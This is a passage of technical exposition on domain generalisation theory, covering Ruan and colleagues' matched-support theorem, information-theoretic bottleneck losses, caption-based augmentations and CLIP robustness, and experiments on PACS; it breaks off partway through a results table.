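Kostin and colleagues asked how well a learner can do with the domains it has. Ruan and colleagues instead assume that the encoder's designer knows every domain. They derive an exact condition on the representation under which a learner can train on any one domain and predict in any other as well as the raw inputs allow.

### IDG risk

In this theory, a designer chooses the encoder $e$. A learner then gets unlimited data from one source domain $s$ and picks a predictor $h$ with the lowest possible source risk. Usually many predictors achieve that minimum. If some value of the representation (a code) never occurs in the source, $h$ can predict anything for that code without raising its source risk.

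The idealised domain generalisation risk, or IDG risk, assumes that the learner picks the worst of these predictors for the target $t$:

$$R_{\text{IDG}}(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,t)}\left[\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}^*_s(e)} R_t(h\circ e)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{H}^*_s(e)$ is the set of predictors on top of $e$ with the lowest source risk. The supremum runs over predictors, while the expectation runs over pairs of domains. IDG risk is therefore not a worst-case domain risk. A target that comes up 1% of the time adds at most 0.01 to it under the 0-1 loss, even if the predictor gets every case there wrong.

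Suppose hospital A stains its slides dark and hospital B stains them pale. At each hospital, half of the patches contain tumour, and the appearance of the cells determines the label. The source and target are chosen independently, and each is equally likely to be A or B. The table compares four encoders. Pooled error is the lowest error a single predictor can achieve on both hospitals' patches together.

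| What the code records | Pooled error | Same codes at A and B | Worst error at the same hospital | Worst error at the other hospital | IDG risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain and cells | 0 | No | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Dark tumour or pale normal" against the rest | 0.5 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cells only | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first encoder, the training data from A contains no codes for pale patches, so a predictor trained there may misclassify all pale patches. The third encoder gives dark tumour patches and pale normal ones the same code, as in the reversed-label example of Zhao and colleagues. Only the last encoder has both a pooled error of zero and the same codes at both hospitals.

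### What the theory assumes

The theorem needs several assumptions about the domains and the learner.

- All domains share one Bayes predictor. At each input, a single prediction is the best one in every domain where that input occurs. For the 0-1 loss this is weaker than covariate shift. A given patch may contain tumour with probability 0.9 at one hospital and 0.6 at another, because "tumour" is the best guess at both.
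- Every domain has the same set of Bayes predictions. Each hospital must have some patches for which "tumour" is the best guess and some for which "normal" is. No encoder could help a learner whose only source hospital sends nothing but normal tissue.
- The predictor $h$ can be any function of the representation.
- All spaces are discrete, and there are at least as many codes as Bayes predictions.
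- Every pair of domains has a positive probability of being source and target.

Ruan and colleagues expect all their assumptions to hold in practice. Discreteness is easy to accept because a computer can store only finitely many values. The second assumption is harder to accept for some losses. Suppose the patches at one hospital have tumour probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and those at another have 0.7 and 0.4. Under the 0-1 loss, the Bayes predictions at both hospitals are "tumour" and "normal". Under the log loss, the Bayes predictions are the probabilities themselves, so the two hospitals have none in common.

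The most important assumption is that the predictor $h$ can be any function. Such a predictor may be perfect on every code in the training data and still be badly wrong on a new one. In practice, training favours smoother functions, and the researchers concede that a restricted class of predictors would probably allow a weaker condition on support.

### The theorem

Under these assumptions, an encoder minimises the IDG risk if and only if it meets two conditions:

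1. **Minimal pooled risk.** Across all domains together, the best predictor from the representation does as well as the best predictor from the raw input.
2. **Matched support.** The same codes occur in every domain: $\text{supp}(Z\mid d)=\text{supp}(Z)$ for all $d$.

The minimum average risk over source-target pairs is the Bayes risk on the raw inputs, averaged over targets. Since every pair of domains has positive probability, an encoder can reach this minimum only if it achieves the lowest possible risk on every target from every source.

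The conditions are sufficient for transfer. If one code contained inputs with different Bayes predictions, any prediction at that code would differ from the Bayes prediction for some of them, and the pooled risk would be higher than the minimum achievable from the raw inputs. So under minimal pooled risk, all inputs that share a code have the same Bayes prediction, and every source-optimal predictor must make that prediction at every code in the source. Under matched support, the target has no other codes, so even the worst source-optimal predictor agrees with the Bayes predictor on the whole target.

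For the converse, suppose an encoder reaches the minimum. A predictor that is optimal on one source must then be optimal on every target, so a single predictor achieves the lowest risk on every domain and the pooled risk is minimal. Now suppose the supports differ, so that some domain has codes that another lacks. Let the first be the target and the second the source. (The printed proof mistakenly compares the source's support with itself here, instead of with the target's.) The source data do not constrain the prediction at the missing codes, and the worst source-optimal predictor gets them wrong. With the 0-1 loss and no label noise, its error equals the share of the target that falls on missing codes. If one patch in five at the target hospital has a code that the source lacks, the worst error is 0.2.

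The supports must be equal only because every domain serves as the source in turn. For a fixed source and target, it is enough that every target code also occurs in the source. If an engineer pools data from three hospitals as the source, each target code needs to occur in at least one of them.

The first condition also implies an invariance close to the one behind IRM, since the optimal predictors in two domains must agree wherever the domains' codes overlap. But IRM does not require the codes to overlap, and when they don't, any two predictors satisfy this requirement trivially.

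### Why the distributions can differ

Hospitals A and B in the first section had tumour rates of 90% and 10%. Forcing the representation to have the same distribution at both made their error rates add up to at least 0.8. If the encoder instead outputs one bit recording whether the cells look like tumour, the bit is 1 for 90% of patches at A and 10% at B, so the distributions are very different. But both values occur at both hospitals, and a predictor trained at either one makes no mistakes at the other.

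The support-based bound of Johansson and colleagues had already suggested a similar condition, but a bound can show that a condition is sufficient without showing that it is necessary. The theorem shows both. Under the stated assumptions, some encoder always meets its two conditions together, such as one that outputs the Bayes prediction for each input.

However, building that encoder would require solving the whole task, so knowing that it exists doesn't help to find it. Other encoders also qualify. For example, one that records both nucleus size and tumour status qualifies if each combination of the two occurs at every hospital and the two together determine the best guess.

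The designer needs target inputs to check whether supports match and target labels to check the pooled risk. Without labels, the designer would accept the third encoder in the table, because it has no errors at hospital A and produces the same two codes, in the same proportions, at hospital B. Ruan and colleagues list the need for a labelled target domain as a drawback of their theorem.

### Nearly meeting the conditions

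No trained network will meet both conditions exactly, and the theorem doesn't cover encoders that only come close. A small calculation shows that nearly meeting the conditions can bring no benefit.

The first encoder in the table has four codes: dark tumour, dark normal, pale tumour and pale normal. Suppose a little noise makes the encoder ignore the patch with probability 0.001 and output one of the four codes at random. Each patch then gets its own code with probability 0.99925 and each of the other three with probability 0.00025. Every code now occurs at both hospitals, so the supports match exactly. The best pooled predictor errs only when a patch gets one of the two codes for the opposite label, which happens with probability 0.0005.

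Now train at hospital A. The only patches there with the code "pale tumour" are strays, half of them tumour and half normal, so both guesses are equally good. The same is true of "pale normal". A predictor that gets both of these codes backwards is therefore still optimal at A. At hospital B it is wrong about every patch that keeps its own code, and also about those that stray to the dark code for the opposite label:

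$$0.99925+0.00025=0.9995.$$

A source-optimal predictor can therefore misclassify 99.95% of the target even though the supports match and the pooled error is 0.05%. This failure doesn't depend on ties between optimal predictors. If dark normal patches were mapped to "pale tumour" slightly more often than dark tumour patches were, and the reverse held for "pale normal", the backwards predictor would be the only optimal one.

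Support is a yes-or-no property. It treats a code that one source patch in four thousand receives in the same way as a code that half of them receive. To get a guarantee that survives small errors, we have to limit how rare the target's codes can be in the source. Suppose no code is more than $w$ times as common in the target as in the source (with $w\ge1$), and let $\varepsilon$ be the pooled error over two equally likely domains. The argument behind the Ben-David bound then gives, for every source-optimal $h$,

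$$R_t(h\circ e)\le 4w\varepsilon.$$

Let $h_0$ be the best pooled predictor, with errors $a$ on the source and $b$ on the target, where $a+b=2\varepsilon$. The source-optimal $h$ also has a source error of at most $a$, so the two predictors disagree on at most $2a$ of the source and $2wa$ of the target. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most $b+2wa$, which is no more than $4w\varepsilon$. With $w=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.0005$, the target error is at most 2%. In the four-code example, $w$ is 1,999 and the bound is about 4, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 1.

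A learner with finite data can fail even when both conditions hold exactly. Suppose each patch strays with probability 0.0005, and only to the code for the same label and the other stain. The pooled error is then zero and the supports match, so the theorem guarantees a perfect result at hospital B from unlimited data at hospital A. But with only 1,000 patches from A, there is a 61% chance that none strays, which would leave the learner with no examples of the two codes that almost all patches at B receive.

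The problem does show up in measures of mismatch that vary by degree. With a density threshold of 0.01, the support divergence of Johansson and colleagues is 0.999 out of a possible 1 in the four-code example. The guarantee in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) depends mainly on the mutual information between representation and domain, which is how much a code reveals about where the patch came from. Here that is 0.994 bits, and 1 bit would identify the hospital with certainty.

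Mutual information between the encoder's output and the domain errs in the other direction, because it can be well above zero for an encoder that transfers perfectly. It is 0.53 bits for the one-bit encoder at the hospitals with tumour rates of 90% and 10%. The guarantee in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* supports matching only when label noise is low. It also depends on the unseen domain, so the paper matches the training domains and treats them as a proxy.

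### No free lunch without target information

Ruan and colleagues prove that, under the 0-1 loss, no procedure for choosing an encoder is safe if it uses only source data. They compare the chosen encoder with a constant one, which maps every input to the same code and so forces the predictor to always guess the most common label in the source. If the chosen encoder beats the constant one on some target made up of unseen inputs, it does worse than the constant one on infinitely many other targets.

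The construction is short. Suppose 60% of source patches are normal, so the constant guess is "normal".

1. The encoder beats the constant one on some target outside the source, so it must send at least one unseen patch to a code where the source-optimal predictor says "tumour". Otherwise the two would make the same guesses there.
2. Build a target in which that patch accounts for 90% of the probability, and let its label be "normal".
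3. Distribute the other 10% exactly as in the source, so that the target still has every Bayes prediction.

The predictor that uses the encoder is wrong on at least 90% of the target. The constant guess is wrong only on the tumour patches in the remaining 10%. These patches make up 4% of the target, and the constant guess could not be wrong on more than 10% whatever the source. For an encoder that gives each patch one fixed code, the constant guess still has the lower error if the 90% is replaced by any share above a half, so there are infinitely many such targets.

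This target satisfies all the assumptions. A shared Bayes predictor restricts an input's label only in domains where that input occurs, and the patch never occurs in the source. The favourable target and the bad one may well give the patch different labels, and if so they cannot belong to the same family of domains. But the source data are identical in both families, so the designer cannot tell which family is the real one.

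The error can be even higher if the encoder sends an unseen patch to a code that never occurs in the source. The source then doesn't constrain the prediction at that code, so concentrating a target on the patch can bring the error of the worst source-optimal predictor arbitrarily close to 1. An encoder can avoid doing worse than the constant guess on unseen inputs only if it leads to that same guess on all of them, which also prevents it from doing better.

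The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews, are stronger in one respect, because their learner also sees unlabelled target inputs. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the structure that connects what a learner observes to what it does not. Once that structure is fixed, some concept classes allow guarantees. Over an infinite domain, however, changing only the structure can make the paper's bounds arbitrarily large, so a guarantee can't depend on the concept class alone.

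### Are the bad targets contrived?

The example uses a single patch for simplicity, although no real hospital sends the same patch nine times out of ten. The arithmetic is the same if the 90% is spread over thousands of unseen patches, as long as they are all normal and the predictor labels them all "tumour". A new scanner whose artefacts resemble tumour could produce a similar effect on a smaller scale.

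The labels are less plausible. To do this much damage, they have to contradict the predictor on nearly every unseen input, and there is no sign that tissue follows such a pattern. The proposition shows that bad targets exist, but not how often they occur. Ruan and colleagues go too far when their poster presents it as an explanation for the failure of current methods. It applies equally to every way of choosing an encoder from source data, including ordinary training, so it can't explain why one method does no better than another on a benchmark that wasn't designed to be adversarial.

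Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, take the objection seriously. Many models, they observe, cope well with targets that differ considerably from their training data, while most theory bounds the target error by the discrepancy between the two and rarely promises high accuracy. They replace the worst case with an assumption. The learner has a set of candidate feature maps, and at least one of them connects the domains in the right way:

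- It keeps everything needed for optimal classification in the source, with a margin between the regions that call for different labels.
- It places every target point within half of that margin of some source point.
- Source and target points that it places this close together have the same best label.

The second requirement relaxes matched support, since a target point need only be near a source point. The predictor is a nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a point by a vote among the closest training points, so its labels between training points can't be arbitrary. The first requirement would also rule out the stray codes above, because it requires one label to be clearly more probable than the others at every feature value in the source.

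Even if a good map exists, the learner may not be able to find it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that source data alone are enough only if every map that allows optimal classification in the source also connects the two domains correctly. Suppose the candidates are stain colour and nucleus size, and size is the right one. The learner can reject colour without seeing the target if colour predicts tumour poorly in the source, but not if both predict perfectly there. So the reply to the objection that bad targets are contrived still holds in this gentler setting. Any grounds for thinking a bad target improbable have to come from outside the source data.

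Unlabelled target inputs are sometimes enough for the learner to choose the right feature. If the new hospital's slides are green and no source slide was, a map based on colour places target points far from every source point, so the learner can reject it. This works whenever every map that is accurate in the source and places target points close to source points also labels the target correctly. It fails if the target contains the familiar colours and sizes in the opposite combinations, because the colour map and the size map then both meet these two conditions but disagree about every patch.

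*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that nobody can estimate a classifier's target accuracy without an assumption about the shift, even knowing the full source distribution and the full distribution of target inputs. For example, suppose half of the source patients are ill, a finding occurs in 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones, and the classifier predicts "ill" if the finding is present and "healthy" otherwise. In the target, 36% of patients have the finding. These data fit both covariate shift, under which the classifier is right 83% of the time, and label shift, under which one target patient in ten is ill and the classifier is right 72% of the time.

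A few labelled target examples can be enough to choose between candidate maps when unlabelled inputs are not. If two maps disagree about every target patch and the labels contain no noise, a single labelled patch decides between them. A richer set of candidates requires more labels, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the number by a measure of the set's complexity that they call the distance dimension. Their procedure trains a nearest-neighbour classifier on the source for each map and keeps the map with the fewest errors on the labelled target examples.

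## Training objectives that match support across domains

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' procedure chooses among existing feature maps. Training a new encoder requires a loss that falls as the encoder approaches the two conditions of Ruan and colleagues' theorem, minimal pooled risk and matched support. Pooled risk is already a loss, but matched support is harder to turn into one because supports either match or don't, and training requires a quantity that changes gradually.

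Ruan and colleagues therefore replace the constraint on support with a weighted penalty:

$$\min_e\; R(Y\mid Z)+\lambda\,B(Z,D).$$

Here $R(Y\mid Z)$ is the lowest pooled risk any predictor can reach from the representation, $D$ is the domain, $B$ is the domain bottleneck and $\lambda$ is its weight. A penalty can serve as $B$ if, among encoders that keep everything needed for the best predictions, those that minimise the penalty match support across domains.

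### Penalising support directly

Johansson and colleagues suggested replacing the yes-or-no test in their support divergence with a hinge loss, which has a useful gradient but loosens their bound. Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Support Alignment*, developed a penalty that measures how far each domain's points lie from the other domain's support:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_S}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z,\text{supp}\,P_T)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_T}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z,\text{supp}\,P_S)\big].$$

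It is zero exactly when the supports match, no matter how much the proportions differ. In practice, the method trains a domain classifier and measures these distances on the classifier's one-dimensional output.

A small training batch can miss part of a domain's support. At hospital B, where one patch in ten contains tumour, a batch of ten patches has no tumour 35% of the time. Hospital A's tumour patches then appear to lie outside B's support. Tong and colleagues found that training on small batches brought the result closer to matching the full distributions rather than only their supports, so they also compare each batch with up to 1,000 stored outputs per domain.

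The researchers tested the method on transfer from USPS to MNIST, two sets of handwritten digits, with unlabelled target images available in training. The source had equal numbers of each digit, and they varied the proportions in the target. The table shows median accuracy over five runs, both averaged over digits and for the worst digit.

| Method | Equal proportions: average | Worst digit | Very unequal proportions: average | Worst digit |
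|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.9% | 20.3% | 71.3% | 16.6% |
| DANN | 97.8% | 96.0% | 57.8% | 0.9% |
| Support alignment | 94.1% | 88.9% | 90.4% | 68.4% |

Matching distributions worked slightly better when the proportions were equal and failed badly when they were not.

### Mutual information between representation and domain

Ruan and colleagues use penalties from information theory instead. The mutual information between representation and domain is

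$$I(Z;D)=H(D)-H(D\mid Z),$$

where $H(D)$ is the uncertainty about the domain and $H(D\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the code. It is zero only if $Z$ has the same distribution in every domain, which is stricter than matched support. It was 0.53 bits for the previous section's one-bit encoder, which records tumour status and transfers perfectly.

Mutual information can still serve as a domain bottleneck because the best encoder does not need to bring it to zero. Let $M$ be the Bayes prediction for an input. If the code determines $M$, then

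$$I(Z;D)=I(M;D)+I(Z;D\mid M).$$

The data determine $I(M;D)$, which is 0.53 bits in the example. Only $I(Z;D\mid M)$ depends on the encoder, and it reaches zero when inputs with the same Bayes prediction have the same distribution of codes in every domain. The theorem assumes that every Bayes prediction occurs in every domain, so the codes have the same support in every domain when this term is zero.

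This argument requires the encoder to keep all the information about the label, but with a weighted penalty, an encoder that discards some of it can have a lower total loss. If we measure pooled risk by log loss in bits, the one-bit encoder has a penalty of $0.53\lambda$ and no prediction loss, while the constant encoder has a prediction loss of 1 bit and no penalty. The constant encoder therefore has the lower total once the weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.9, even though it is useless for prediction. If the weight is too small, however, a network trained on limited data may keep domain features that help it fit that data.

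### The CAD loss

DANN also penalises the mutual information $I(Z;D)$, which it estimates with a domain classifier. The classifier's average log loss is at least $H(D\mid Z)$, so the estimate, $H(D)$ minus that loss, is at most $I(Z;D)$. Training the encoder to raise the loss therefore reduces only a lower bound, and the mutual information itself can stay high. For example, if two hospitals are equally common and the classifier always gives each a probability of one half, its loss is 1 bit and the estimate is zero, even if every code identifies its hospital.

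Ruan and colleagues' contrastive adversarial domain (CAD) loss replaces the trained classifier with comparisons between images. For a training image $x$ from domain $d$, it works as follows.

1. Compute the representation $z=e(x)$.
2. Draw $n$ other images, note the domain of each, and compute their representations.
3. Score each image $x'$ by the inner product $e(x')^\top z$, and convert the scores to weights that add up to 1: $w(x')=\exp(e(x')^\top z)\,/\sum_{x''}\exp(e(x'')^\top z)$.
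4. Add up the weights of the images from domains other than $d$. The penalty is minus the logarithm of this sum.
5. Add $\lambda$ times the penalty to the prediction loss, and adjust the encoder to lower the total.

Suppose we compare a patch from hospital A with two other patches from A and two from B. If its scores with A's patches are 3 points higher than with B's, B's patches have a total weight of 0.047 and the penalty is 3.05. If all four scores are equal, B's total weight is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. When all patches from the same hospital share one representation, the average penalty cannot be lower than 0.69, because the average inner product between the two clusters cannot exceed the average within them.

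The total weight on a domain estimates the probability that the code came from that domain. This estimate replaces DANN's domain classifier and has no parameters of its own, so there is no second network to train against the encoder.

The resulting bound is still on the same side as DANN's, since any imperfect estimate of the domain has a loss of at least $H(D\mid Z)$. Unlike DANN's, its gap closes as the number of comparison images grows, provided the scores correctly reflect how likely each image is given the code. Ruan and colleagues describe their use of one batch of images as a crude approximation, so the advantage is clear only in the limit.

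They also changed the formula to make training more stable. The derived objective minimises the logarithm of the weight on the image's own domain, but its gradient explodes as that weight approaches zero. They instead maximise the logarithm of the weight on the other domains, which has the same optimum and avoids this problem.

### Conditioning on the label

When tumour rates differ, the CAD loss can pull together patches with different labels. Suppose each of the two hospitals contributes 100 patches, with 90 tumour patches from A and 10 from B. If a tumour patch from A scores highly only with other tumour patches, about a tenth of its weight falls on B and its penalty is 2.3. Scoring equally with every patch, including B's 90 normal ones, would lower the penalty to 0.69.

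The conditional version of CAD avoids this by comparing each image only with images that have the same label. It penalises $I(Z;D\mid Y)$, the information the representation gives about the domain once we know the label. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves that this quantity is zero exactly when each class has the same distribution of representations in every domain. When it is zero and every class occurs in every domain, the supports match.

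The one-bit encoder has a conditional penalty of zero whatever the tumour rates are, so keeping the label adds no penalty, and the constant encoder is no better at any penalty weight. This removes the conflict that Zhao and colleagues proved between aligned representations and unequal label proportions.

Ruan and colleagues derive the conditional version for the case where the input determines the label. When labels are noisy, this version can penalise a good encoder. Suppose patches at hospitals A and B look either suspicious or benign, and at both hospitals 90% of suspicious-looking patches and 10% of benign-looking ones contain tumour. Suspicious-looking patches make up 90% of patches at A and 10% at B. An encoder that records only this appearance transfers perfectly. But among patches with tumour, 99% look suspicious at A and only 50% at B, so the conditional penalty is above zero.

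Even without label noise, the condition is stricter than matched support. If large nuclei are more common in one hospital's tumours than in the other's, the conditional penalty favours dropping nucleus size, even though an encoder that keeps it can still transfer perfectly. The penalty also requires labels during training, and with hundreds of classes, a batch may contain few images of the same class from different domains.

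### The entropy bottleneck

The entropy bottleneck penalises $H(Z)$, the entropy of the code, as Ahuja and colleagues' method does. If the encoder is deterministic, this equals the information that the code contains about the input, which splits into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(Z;X)=I(Z;D)+I(Z;X\mid D).$$

Lowering the entropy therefore removes information about the domain without requiring domain labels, so it can be used on images collected from the web, which rarely have them.

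The entropy bottleneck also reduces the other part, $I(Z;X\mid D)$, which is information about variation within a domain. If nucleus size has the same distribution in both hospitals' tumours and in both hospitals' normal tissue, conditional CAD does not penalise the representation for keeping it. The entropy bottleneck removes it unless it helps to predict the label. This does no harm for tumour detection, but the representation would be less useful for a later task that depends on nucleus size.

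To estimate the entropy $H(Z)$, Ruan and colleagues train a second model $q$ that assigns a probability to each code, and penalise $-\log q(Z)$. The average penalty is never below $H(Z)$, so minimising it lowers an upper bound on the entropy. Entropy requires discrete codes, but rounding the codes gives no useful gradient, so they add random noise to the codes during training instead.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ has to stay below 1. Encoding a balanced binary label reduces the prediction loss by 1 bit and adds $\lambda$ bits of penalty. Ruan and colleagues state in their appendix that the method recovers the optimal encoder for any weight above 1, but the condition should be a weight below 1. A code cannot contain more information about the prediction target than about the input, so when $\lambda$ is above 1 the constant encoder always has the lowest loss.

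### Augmentations in place of labels

All of these objectives still require a variable to predict. An engineer who had labels from every domain could train on the target domain directly, so Ruan and colleagues show how to replace labels with augmentations. An augmentation $A$ is a random transformation of an input $x$, with distribution $p(A\mid x)$, such as a random crop of an image or a caption that somebody might write for it. The theory requires augmentations to have two properties.

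- **It preserves the Bayes prediction.** If two inputs have the same distribution of augmentations, they also have the same Bayes prediction.
- **It is domain-agnostic.** The set of distributions $\{p(A\mid x)\}$ is the same in every domain.

Under these conditions and the assumptions of the earlier theorem, any solution of

$$\max_e\; I(A;Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{supp}(Z\mid d)=\text{supp}(Z)\ \text{ for all } d$$

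minimises the IDG risk.

This follows from grouping inputs by their distribution of augmentations. Because the augmentation is domain-agnostic, every group occurs in every domain. An encoder that records only the group therefore matches support and keeps all the input's information about $A$. Any other solution must keep as much information about $A$, so its code must also determine the group. The group determines the Bayes prediction, so the pooled risk is minimal and both conditions of the theorem hold.

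The same encoder works for every task whose Bayes predictions the augmentation preserves, and nobody has to choose the task in advance. Under the proposition, training needs no labels from the target domain, but it still needs images from every domain, including the target.

### Photographs and sketches of dogs and cats

Suppose the task is to classify images as dogs or cats, the domains are photographs and sketches, and half the images in each domain show dogs.

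Random crops preserve the animal if they are not too small. But a crop of a photograph is still a piece of a photograph, so no photograph has the same distribution of crops as any sketch. Crops are therefore not domain-agnostic. For simplicity, we can treat each combination of animal and style as one group, which gives four groups that each occur in only one domain. An encoder with matched support then has to merge photographs with sketches. It can give photographs and sketches of the same animal the same code, or it can pair dog photographs with cat sketches and cat photographs with dog sketches. Both encoders keep 1 bit of information about the crops, so they score equally on the objective, even though the second fails completely.

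An entropy bottleneck doesn't solve this. *MEASURE* (2025), a paper on classifying sleep stages, considers representations of one view of the data that keep everything it shares with a second view, and proves that the most compact of them is the most domain-invariant. But even this one keeps domain information that both views share, such as the style of a sketch when the views are two crops of it.

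If the augmentation is the caption "a dog" or "a cat", there are only two groups, dogs and cats, and each occurs in both domains. The caption joins the photograph of a dog to the sketch of a dog, so it has both required properties. The caption allows the encoder to discard style, but the bottleneck is still needed to make the encoder do so, because an encoder that records both style and animal also keeps all the information about the caption.

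If the captions are "a photo of a dog" and "a sketch of a dog", there are again four groups and the same problem as with crops. The theory treats captions as unrelated symbols, but a real text encoder may place these two close together because both mention a dog, which would favour the right pairing.

Most real captions probably fall between these cases. Suppose 30% of captions for sketches mention that the image is a sketch, and captions for photographs never mention style. Recording style adds 0.17 bits of information about the caption, while recording the animal adds 1 bit. If the objective penalises $I(Z;D)$ with a weight of 0.5, recording style incurs a penalty of 0.5 bits, which is more than the 0.17 bits it adds, so the best encoder drops style and keeps the animal. Captions that are only roughly domain-agnostic can therefore be good enough when combined with a bottleneck.

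### Training with InfoNCE

We cannot compute $I(A;Z)$ directly for images and captions, so Ruan and colleagues use the contrastive loss from the first section, known as InfoNCE. With one positive and $n$ negatives, it satisfies

$$I(A;Z)\;\ge\;\log(n+1)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}.$$

This is a lower bound on a quantity we want to be high, and lowering the loss raises the bound. In the first section's example with three negatives, the bound is zero when all scores are equal and 1.25 nats when the positive's score is 3 points above each negative's (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

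*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) derived the bound. Up to a constant, the best possible score is the log of the ratio between an augmentation's probability given the representation and its overall probability. For example, a caption that is ten times as likely for its image as for a random one should score $\log 10$ plus that constant.

The bound cannot exceed $\log(n+1)$, which is 1.39 with three negatives, however much information the representation contains about the caption. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the true mutual information is likely to exceed this limit for natural images. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their modified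 loss gave much better estimates, but the features learned with it were no more useful for later tasks.

This weakens Ruan and colleagues' argument less than it may seem to, because their proof requires the code to determine the distribution of captions for an image and doesn't need an accurate estimate of the mutual information. Ryu and colleagues likewise conclude that contrastive learning benefits from learning probability ratios, not from measuring information accurately.

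### The caption hypothesis about CLIP

Ruan and colleagues argue that CLIP is robust because its captions are nearly domain-agnostic, unlike the crops and colour changes used in training on images alone.

CLIP does not fully meet the conditions of the proposition, because its training has no explicit domain bottleneck. Ruan and colleagues conjecture that ordinary gradient training acts as a bottleneck by discarding unneeded information. Without an effect like this, CLIP's image encoder could keep information about style and still match images to captions perfectly.

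Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) report measurements consistent with this in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*. They wrote detailed captions for PACS images, including descriptions of style, and measured how much domain information CLIP's representations contained. The text representations contained almost none, while the image representations contained a substantial amount. The captions thus seem to give a nearly domain-agnostic training signal even when they mention style, but CLIP's image encoder still retains style. The text result is surprising because the captions described style, and the measure may detect only the main differences between captions.

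Lyou and colleagues also trained image encoders to place each class near a fixed vector, with a penalty on variation within the class. On OfficeHome, using the representation of a short caption such as "a photo of a dog" as the vector gave 79.0% accuracy on unseen domains, while using a random vector for each class still gave 76.6%. A random vector has no meaning, but it is the same for a class in every domain, as Ruan and colleagues' theory requires. Meaning mattered much more on DomainNet, which has 345 classes, where captions reached 58.3% and random vectors 36.4%.

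Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) offer a rival theory, with a different prediction about captions, in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. They analyse linear encoders trained on data with misleading correlations, such as cows that nearly always stand on grass. Grass varies less than cows do, so an encoder learns it more easily in ordinary training. In contrastive training, the encoder must also distinguish one cow picture from another, which helps it learn the cows' varied features if the captions describe them. Captions can also help an encoder learn about one class from pictures of another. For example, a caption that mentions a leafless tree behind a wolf helps the encoder separate trees from green leaves.

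In Xue and colleagues' theory, captions that only name the class do not improve robustness, whereas in Ruan and colleagues' theory "a dog" is an ideal caption. Ruan and colleagues assume unlimited data from every domain, while Xue and colleagues consider a finite training set in which the background predicts the class. A caption that describes the animal in detail but leaves out the style could be good under both theories.

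Captions may also matter less than either theory suggests. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness almost entirely to the diversity of its training images, and reports no benefit from language supervision over standard supervised learning on the same images.

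## Experiments that give or withhold the target domain

Ruan and colleagues tested their theorem on PACS, the dataset with seven classes in four styles, in three steps.

1. They trained an encoder on labelled images from all four domains, with or without a domain bottleneck, and then froze it.
2. For each pair of source and target domains, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output for the source images.
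3. They measured the classifier's log-likelihood on the target, which is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label. A perfect score is 0.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, so they treated the dataset as the whole population and set no images aside for testing.

### Imitating the worst source predictor

IDG risk depends on the worst source-optimal predictor, which ordinary training is not designed to find. To approximate that predictor, Ruan and colleagues added the target images to the classifier's training data, giving each image a randomly chosen wrong label and a weight of 0.00001.

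Suppose a code occurs in ten source images of dogs and in ten target images mislabelled as cats. The source images count 100,000 times as much, so the classifier learns "dog". If the code occurs only in the target, the classifier has only the wrong labels to learn from, so it learns "cat". Most of the errors caused by the wrong labels therefore occur where the source and target supports differ.

This procedure may miss the true worst case. The theorem allows any predictor, but a linear classifier cannot fit every combination of wrong labels. The researchers also chose one weight for all encoders by trying values from $10^{-10}$ to 1 on those without a bottleneck. They report that this weight seemed reasonable for the others too, but a different one might have reduced the performance of encoders with a bottleneck further.

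Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, search for a bad predictor without target labels by training a linear "critic" to agree with a given classifier on the source and disagree with it on target inputs. They use the resulting disagreement to bound the classifier's target error. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains that the bound assumes the critic finds at least as much disagreement as the true labels would produce. The PACS experiment has a similar weakness, since an incomplete search makes an encoder look safer than it is.

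### Worst-case results

Both the CAD and the entropy bottleneck improved the worst-case log-likelihood significantly, and Ruan and colleagues describe the result as nearly equal to the source level of 0. Raising the bottleneck's weight narrowed the gap between source and target. Target performance improved until the weight reached about 100, where source performance began to fall. The entropy bottleneck was much more sensitive to its weight than the CAD bottleneck was. At low weights it did worse than no bottleneck, because it also makes the codes discrete, which loses information.

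The researchers then withheld the target domain and trained the encoder on only the other three. The worst-case log-likelihood fell from −0.8 to −4.2 (each ±0.2), which means the typical probability given to the right label fell from about 0.45 to about 0.015. The worst predictor was far worse than guessing, since a classifier that gave all seven classes equal probability would score −1.95. Even with the target included, the worst predictor scored well below the source level.

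The size of the drop is hard to interpret because there was no separate test set. When the encoder's training data included the target domain, it included the same labelled images that the researchers later used to measure the target risk. Some of the drop may come from training on those particular images.

### A more ordinary test

A second set of experiments avoids this problem. Ruan and colleagues split each PACS domain into 80% for training and 20% for validation, and measured accuracy on the target's validation images. They used a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also replaced the imitated worst predictor with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between the classes.

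| Encoder training | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
| All four domains, no bottleneck | 95.9% ± 0.5 |
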